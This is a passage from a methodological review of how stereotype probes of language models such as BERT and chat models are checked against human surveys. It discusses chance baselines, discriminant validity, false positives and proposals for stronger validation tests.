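| Ostrow and Lopez | Warmth and competence | GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 | Ratings and descriptions of groups |
| Nicolas and Caliskan | 14 dimensions | ChatGPT 4.5 | Descriptions from earlier research |
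| Di and colleagues | Warmth and competence | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 | None |
| Wu and colleagues | Warmth and competence | Llama 3.3 | None |
| Oldenhof and colleagues | Neither | GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 | Ratings of language varieties |
| *StereoTales* | Neither | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | Ratings of harm |

Like the models tested with probes, chat models reproduce some human stereotypes, but the match is only partial. The clearest parallel is in gender. An and colleagues' probe of BERT ranked men above women on power, status and confidence, and the chat models in Ostrow and Lopez's study rated men highest on competence. BERT also, surprisingly, ranked women's names below men's on warmth, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did not. This supports the view that BERT's warmth result came from the probe or the coding, although differences between the models could also explain it.

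Chat models are also sensitive to wording. Their results depend on the type of question and the role they have to play, much as Cao and colleagues' results for BERT and RoBERTa depended on the sentence template. In Oldenhof and colleagues' word-sorting task, naming the language varieties and social groups raised the average score by 0.36 on the scale from −1 to 1.

The racial results are much less certain. None of these studies repeats the comparison of Black-associated and white-associated names on the ABC scales, so there is no evidence that current models link the same names to "brutal" or "educated". Chat training also makes negative words rarer, so a probe could find fewer of them even if the underlying associations remain. The agreement with human ratings that Cao and colleagues found for RoBERTa, a tau of about 0.2, can't be assumed for current models either, because no study in the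 table compares a current model with human ratings on the sixteen scales.

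## How much does a match with human stereotypes prove?

For race, An and colleagues' orderings matched those of white raters on 12 of 15 scales and those of Black raters on 9. For gender, they matched those of white men and white women on 10 scales each. To judge these totals, we need to know how well an uninformative probe would do. Neither An and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues report such a baseline, but we can calculate several from their published tables.

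### Matches expected by chance

The simplest baseline is a coin flip for each scale, which would match the survey on 7.5 of 15 scales on average. The probability of at least 12 matches is:

P(12 or more) = (455 + 105 + 15 + 1) ÷ 32,768 = 0.018

The numbers in brackets are the ways of getting exactly 12, 13, 14 and 15 matches, and 32,768 is the number of possible results of 15 flips. By the same method, the probability is 0.15 for ten or more matches and 0.30 for nine or more. Only the 12 matches with white raters would therefore be surprising. But 12 is the highest of four totals, and the probability that at least one of the four reaches 12 could be as high as 0.07.

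Treating the matches as independent coin flips also overstates the evidence. Raters tend to give a group similar scores on related scales, and one coded word can affect several scales at once, so matches come in clusters. The table shows how much this clustering matters.

| Assumption | 9 or more | 10 or more | 12 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scale is independent | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.018 |
| Matches on any two scales have a correlation of 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
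| One flip decides each dimension | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the last row, one coin flip decides all six agency scales, another the three coded beliefs scales, and a third the six communion scales. A probe then gets at least 12 matches whenever the agency and communion flips both match the stereotypes, which happens a quarter of the time. The real scales are less tightly linked, since the probe ranked Black-associated names higher on power but lower on status. But even a correlation of 0.1 between scales makes 12 matches unremarkable.

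### A rule that needs no probe

A more demanding baseline is a rule that ranks Black people below white people on every scale, without using a language model or any information about particular traits. This rule matches white raters on all 15 coded scales and Black raters on 10, while the probe matches white raters on 12 and Black raters on 9.

The probe departed from the rule only on power, dominance and alternativeness, where it ranked Black-associated names higher. Together, those departures worsened its match with both sets of raters.

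The rule has an unfair advantage, because anyone who has seen the survey can write a rule to fit it. It is also not purely a ranking from good to bad, since neither end of a scale such as "traditional – modern" is clearly better. But the result is similar without the beliefs scales. On the 12 scales for agency and communion, the rule matches white raters on all 12 and Black raters on 8, while the probe matches white raters on 10 and Black raters on 6.

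The race comparison therefore can't show whether the probe recovered specific stereotypes or only a general tendency to link Black-associated names with unfavourable words. An and colleagues note that their clearest word lists are consistent with older tests that found Black-associated names closer to unpleasant words. That tendency would also be a serious bias, but detecting it doesn't require sixteen scales.

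The gender comparison is better evidence that the probe matches human stereotypes, but mostly on agency. A rule that ranks women below men on every scale matches white men's ratings on nine scales and white women's on seven, while the probe matches each group's on ten. On the nine scales that don't measure agency, the probe matches each group's ratings on five, about as many as coin flips would.

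### Discriminant validity

A measure needs discriminant validity as well as convergent validity. That is, it must agree less with measures of different things than with measures of the same thing. A bathroom scale whose readings followed people's height as closely as their weight would lack discriminant validity, even if heavier people usually got higher readings.

One way to check this is to compare the probe's results with survey ratings of the wrong groups. Its race results should match ratings of Black and white people better than ratings of women and men, and its gender results should match ratings of women and men better. For the mismatched comparisons, the table below pairs Black people with women and white people with men. Each cell gives the number of matches out of 15.

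| Probe result | Survey ratings by race (white / Black raters) | Survey ratings by gender (white men / white women) |
|---|---|---|
| Black-associated and white-associated female names | 12 / 9 | 6 / 6 |
| White-associated female and male names | 10 / 7 | 10 / 10 |

The race results pass this check, but the gender results barely do, because they match white raters' views of Black and white people as often as they match anyone's views of women and men. Some overlap is to be expected, since white raters placed both women and Black people lower on all six agency scales. But the overlap makes ten matches weak evidence that the probe found gender stereotypes in particular.

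Nicolas and Caliskan provide a clearer example of how to test both kinds of validity. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, had GPT-3.5 list characteristics that most Americans would associate with various social categories. The category "Black" dropped out because the model returned only warnings for it. For warmth and for competence, they calculated two scores:

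- Direction: whether the words fall at the high or the low end of the dimension.
- Representativeness: how much of the description concerns that dimension at all, whichever end the words fall at.

They then correlated these scores with the same scores for people's own descriptions.

| Model's score | Human warmth direction | Human competence direction | Human warmth representativeness | Human competence representativeness |
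|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth direction | 0.352 | 0.160 | −0.045 | 0.074 |
| Competence direction | 0.185 | 0.501 | 0.073 | 0.173 |
| Warmth representativeness | 0.041 | −0.179 | 0.442 | −0.264 |
| Competence representativeness | 0.043 | 0.195 | −0.259 | 0.503 |

Each of the model's scores correlated most strongly with the matching human score. None correlated significantly with how often people mentioned body parts, which should be unrelated. By contrast, the warmth direction score from SBERT, an older model, correlated at 0.118 with human warmth and 0.096 with human competence. Both correlations were statistically significant, so a researcher who checked only the correlation with warmth might have concluded that the score measured warmth.

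The study also found that GPT-3.5's words for men and women did not differ significantly in warmth direction, but warmth made up more of the description of women. Across all categories, direction explained only about 5% of the variation in representativeness (how much of a description concerns a trait) for warmth and 6% for competence. Because the ABC survey measures only direction, a probe could match it on every scale and still miss that a model describes one group mainly by its warmth and another mainly by its skill.

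Many current bias benchmarks also have trouble with discriminant validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Benchmarks meant to measure bias often agreed weakly with one another. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result that companies report for a new model, agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ-style question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may miss it because of a stereotype or poor reasoning.

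Desai and colleagues also found that a benchmark's results for gender agreed more with its own results for race than with another benchmark's results for gender. The shared method apparently mattered more than the kind of bias. An and colleagues' race and gender results also share a method, including the question format and the coders, so the method may explain some of their overlap. Desai and colleagues point out that weak agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove that any of them is faulty, because "bias" may cover several distinct things.

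### Strong stereotypes are easier to recover

Before researchers probed models like BERT, they compared surveys with static word embeddings. In one of the most thorough comparisons, *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, Joseph and Morgan (2020) surveyed 247 people about 57 identities, such as "doctor", "thug" and "teenager", on 17 dimensions, including gender, race, age, goodness and strength. They compared the answers with scores from 12 sets of embeddings, calculated in several ways.

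To measure accuracy for one belief, such as how old people think a "boy" is, Joseph and Morgan took the identities that the survey placed clearly above or below "boy" in age and calculated what share of them the embeddings put on the correct side. The average accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure is somewhat inflated because they used the best method for each dimension and left out pairs that were too close to order. Across all methods, the average correlation between embeddings and survey was only 0.32.

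Accuracy depended most on how extreme a belief was. It was almost perfect for identities at the ends of a dimension and unreliable for those near the middle. For example, the embeddings correctly ranked "thug" and "criminal" by how strongly people associate them with Black people, but misranked "liberal". They also captured beliefs about gender better than beliefs about race, mainly because the chosen identities differed more in perceived gender. Joseph and Morgan warn that different identities might reverse this result.

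Similarly, An and colleagues' probe matches the survey far more often where the gap between groups is large. Success on a few strong stereotypes therefore gives little reason to trust a probe on weaker ones.

### Testing a discovery tool on known cases

A survey can only confirm associations that somebody has already asked about, so it can't check the ones nobody thought to look for, which an open-ended probe is meant to find. An and colleagues suggest that their probe could find biases that are less well studied in people, or even "entirely peculiar to machines". The survey can't confirm a bias peculiar to machines, because people don't share it.

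Disagreements between the probe and human stereotypes are hard to interpret. The probe's results for power might be wrong, or they might reflect a real association in BERT that people don't have. If researchers count every match as a success and every mismatch as a possible discovery, no result can count against the probe.

A good reply to this objection is that a probe would deserve little trust if it missed well-known stereotypes, just as a metal detector would if it missed coins buried to test it. An and colleagues also describe agreement between a subset of their findings and known stereotypes as one way to validate the probe, not as proof that everything it finds is real.

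But the first test has to resemble the later use, and it doesn't, because famous stereotypes tend to be strong and widely shared, while associations that researchers have overlooked are more likely to be weak or unusual. Joseph and Morgan's results suggest that accuracy is lower for such associations. The comparison with the survey also excludes words that fit no trait scale, which are the most likely to reveal new associations.

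Familiar cases can mislead, as Joseph and Morgan found when they checked a set of embeddings that other researchers had altered to remove gender bias. For the occupations those researchers had studied, the correlation between the embeddings and people's beliefs about gender was only 0.05, so the method seemed to have worked. But the correlation was 0.4 for Joseph and Morgan's own list of identities.

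### Recall and false positives

Checking whether a method recovers known stereotypes tests its recall, the share of true cases that it finds. Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021), in *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, measured recall on a much longer list than the ABC scales. They collected about 2,000 attributes for 274 groups by typing unfinished questions such as "Why are Asian parents so" into Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo and recording the suggested endings. The list therefore draws on what people search for in private rather than what they tell a researcher.

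They then had BERT, RoBERTa and other models complete the same questions. They ranked each model's 200 most likely words by how much the group's name raised each word's probability, and counted how many listed attributes appeared near the top. The models recovered some of the stereotypes, and recall was usually highest for those about countries.

High recall doesn't show how many of the findings are false positives. The list has about seven attributes per group, so even a model that recovered all seven would produce more than 190 other words. Some of those might be stereotypes missing from the list, and others might mean nothing. The list has large gaps. For example, the search engines suggested no stereotypes of gay, lesbian or transgender people.

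SODAPOP's results could match known stereotypes well and still include many false findings. Suppose, in a made-up example, that 40 of its 443 words have a real association with a group and the probe detects 32 of them, a recall of 80%. If it also flags 5% of the other 403 words by chance, that adds about 20 false findings, so nearly 40% of the flagged words are false.

False findings can also have causes other than chance. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (2024) reports several odd results about race and suggests that the test sentences caused them. Writers often mention a person's race only when it differs from what readers would assume, so a sentence that specifies "white" may be unusual input for a model. A significance test would not distinguish the resulting difference from a real one.

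Treating an absence of findings as evidence of fairness is also a mistake. An and colleagues warn against using their probe to conclude that a model has no biases.

### Harm and behaviour in use

Even a real association may do little harm. A match with the ABC survey shows that people recognise a stereotype, but the survey didn't measure whether the stereotype was harmful. Cao and colleagues add that they tested models rather than finished products, and that it is unclear how a model's stereotypes carry over into systems built on it.

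Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, tested whether short bias tests predict bias in what models write. They gave seven chat models short, artificial tests about gender and occupation, such as measuring whether male or female words were more likely to follow "accountant is". They also had the models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English. The model that looked least biased on a short test was also the least biased on the writing tasks only as often as chance would predict.

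This is a warning, but it doesn't prove that short tests are useless. With only seven models, a moderate correlation could easily go undetected. The results of the three writing tasks also agreed little with one another, so there may be no single level of bias for a short test to predict. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that widely used methods rank the same models differently.

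These studies compare models with each other, while the ABC comparisons rank groups within one model. Evidence that a probe works for one use doesn't show that it works for the other. For example, a probe could correctly show that a model links power more strongly to men than to women, yet be useless for deciding which of two models is more biased.

Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences*, argue that the field lacks a formal way to predict when a probe's results will apply to real use. Their framework, EcoLevels, is meant to help researchers choose a suitable probe, reconcile conflicting results and make such predictions. With the ABC scales, researchers might predict that a model that links a group to "threatening" will also write more hostile characters from that group, and then check the model's stories. *An LLM-Native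 Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) did a similar check for personality, comparing questionnaire scores with ratings of the models' responses. It relied mainly on human ratings, because a model acting as judge may share the biases of the models it judges.

### A stronger test

A better comparison would ask raters about the same groups that the probe covers. An and colleagues used names representing eight groups, which form 28 possible pairs, but compared only two pairs with the survey. Even all 28 pairs wouldn't provide much independent evidence, because they share the same eight groups. A stronger test would add other groups by naming them directly, as Cao and colleagues did.

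The test should keep the size of each difference instead of reducing it to "higher" or "lower". For each scale, researchers could correlate the groups' scores in the probe with their scores in the survey. Large differences would then count more than small ones, and a slight change in one rater's answers could no longer turn a match into a mismatch.

The scores also need to show which way a model's answers lean. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) illustrates the problem with a score from 0 to 1 that measures only how far the answers are from an even split. A model that chooses at random ten times will average about 0.25 on this score, which could look like bias.

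Every correlation should come with an interval that reflects who took part. A simple way to estimate it is resampling, in which a program draws a new panel of the same size from the actual raters, allowing some people to appear more than once, and recalculates the correlation. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The program should resample coders, names and questions in the same way, although three coders are too few for this to work well.

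The result depends on which units the program resamples. *Lost in Translation* (2026) covers ten models, so its sample size for comparing families of models is ten, no matter how many questions each model answers. Desai and colleagues similarly resampled whole families of models, because related models tend to get similar scores. In a probe, thousands of multiple-choice questions can't make up for having only a few names or groups.

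People disagree about stereotypes, so a perfect score is not a realistic target for a probe. White and Black raters order Black and white people the same way on only ten of the 15 coded scales, and white men and white women agree about gender on 11. Compared with those figures, the probe's nine matches with Black raters look less like failure, though the rater panels were small and all these figures are uncertain.

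A better ceiling would come from splitting a large panel at random and measuring how well the two halves agree. This gives an estimate of the survey's reliability, where 1 means that a new panel would give the same averages. Researchers can estimate the probe's reliability in the same way by splitting its names or questions. The highest correlation they should expect is:

ceiling = √(reliability of survey × reliability of probe)

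If the survey's reliability is 0.81 and the probe's is 0.64, the ceiling on their correlation is 0.72. An observed correlation of 0.50 would be about 70% of that ceiling. Researchers should calculate the ceiling separately for each dimension, because it will probably be lower for communion than for agency.

**Shuffled names.** An and colleagues shuffled names to test each word, but not to test the final match with the survey. Extending the shuffle to the whole procedure would take four steps:

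1. Coders assign every word the probe tracks to the trait scales once, without seeing any results.
2. A program mixes the names from two groups and divides them at random.
3. It selects the top words for each random set, applies the stored codes and compares the resulting scores with the survey.
4. It repeats this thousands of times and counts how often the random sets match the survey at least as well as the real groups do.

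This would replace the coin-flip calculation with a realistic baseline. The shuffled results would contain the same near-synonyms and related scales as the real ones, so nobody would have to guess how strongly the matches are correlated.

However, shuffling can't show why two sets of names differ. *CogBias* (2026) describes classifiers trained to detect cognitive biases from a model's internal activity. They were 100% accurate, compared with about 50% with shuffled labels, but the researchers concluded that the classifiers had learned to recognise the instructions in the prompt, not the biases. A test with names therefore also needs comparisons within one group, such as between common and rare names of white women. If those names produced an ordering that matched the survey's racial stereotypes, name frequency could explain the original match.

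The probe should also outperform a good-bad baseline, which ranks one group lower on every trait. Researchers could ask raters how favourable each group's image is overall, then check whether the probe still predicts the trait scores among groups with similarly favourable images. The most informative groups are those with mixed stereotypes, such as rich people, whom survey respondents describe as competent but cold.

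Finally, researchers should test the probe's new findings. They could show new raters the newly found words mixed with words that the probe did not flag, and ask which group society associates with each. If raters linked the flagged words to the predicted group no more often than the unflagged words, the probe would have found no new human stereotypes. A bias found only in language models would need a different check, such as whether the same model makes the same association in a story.
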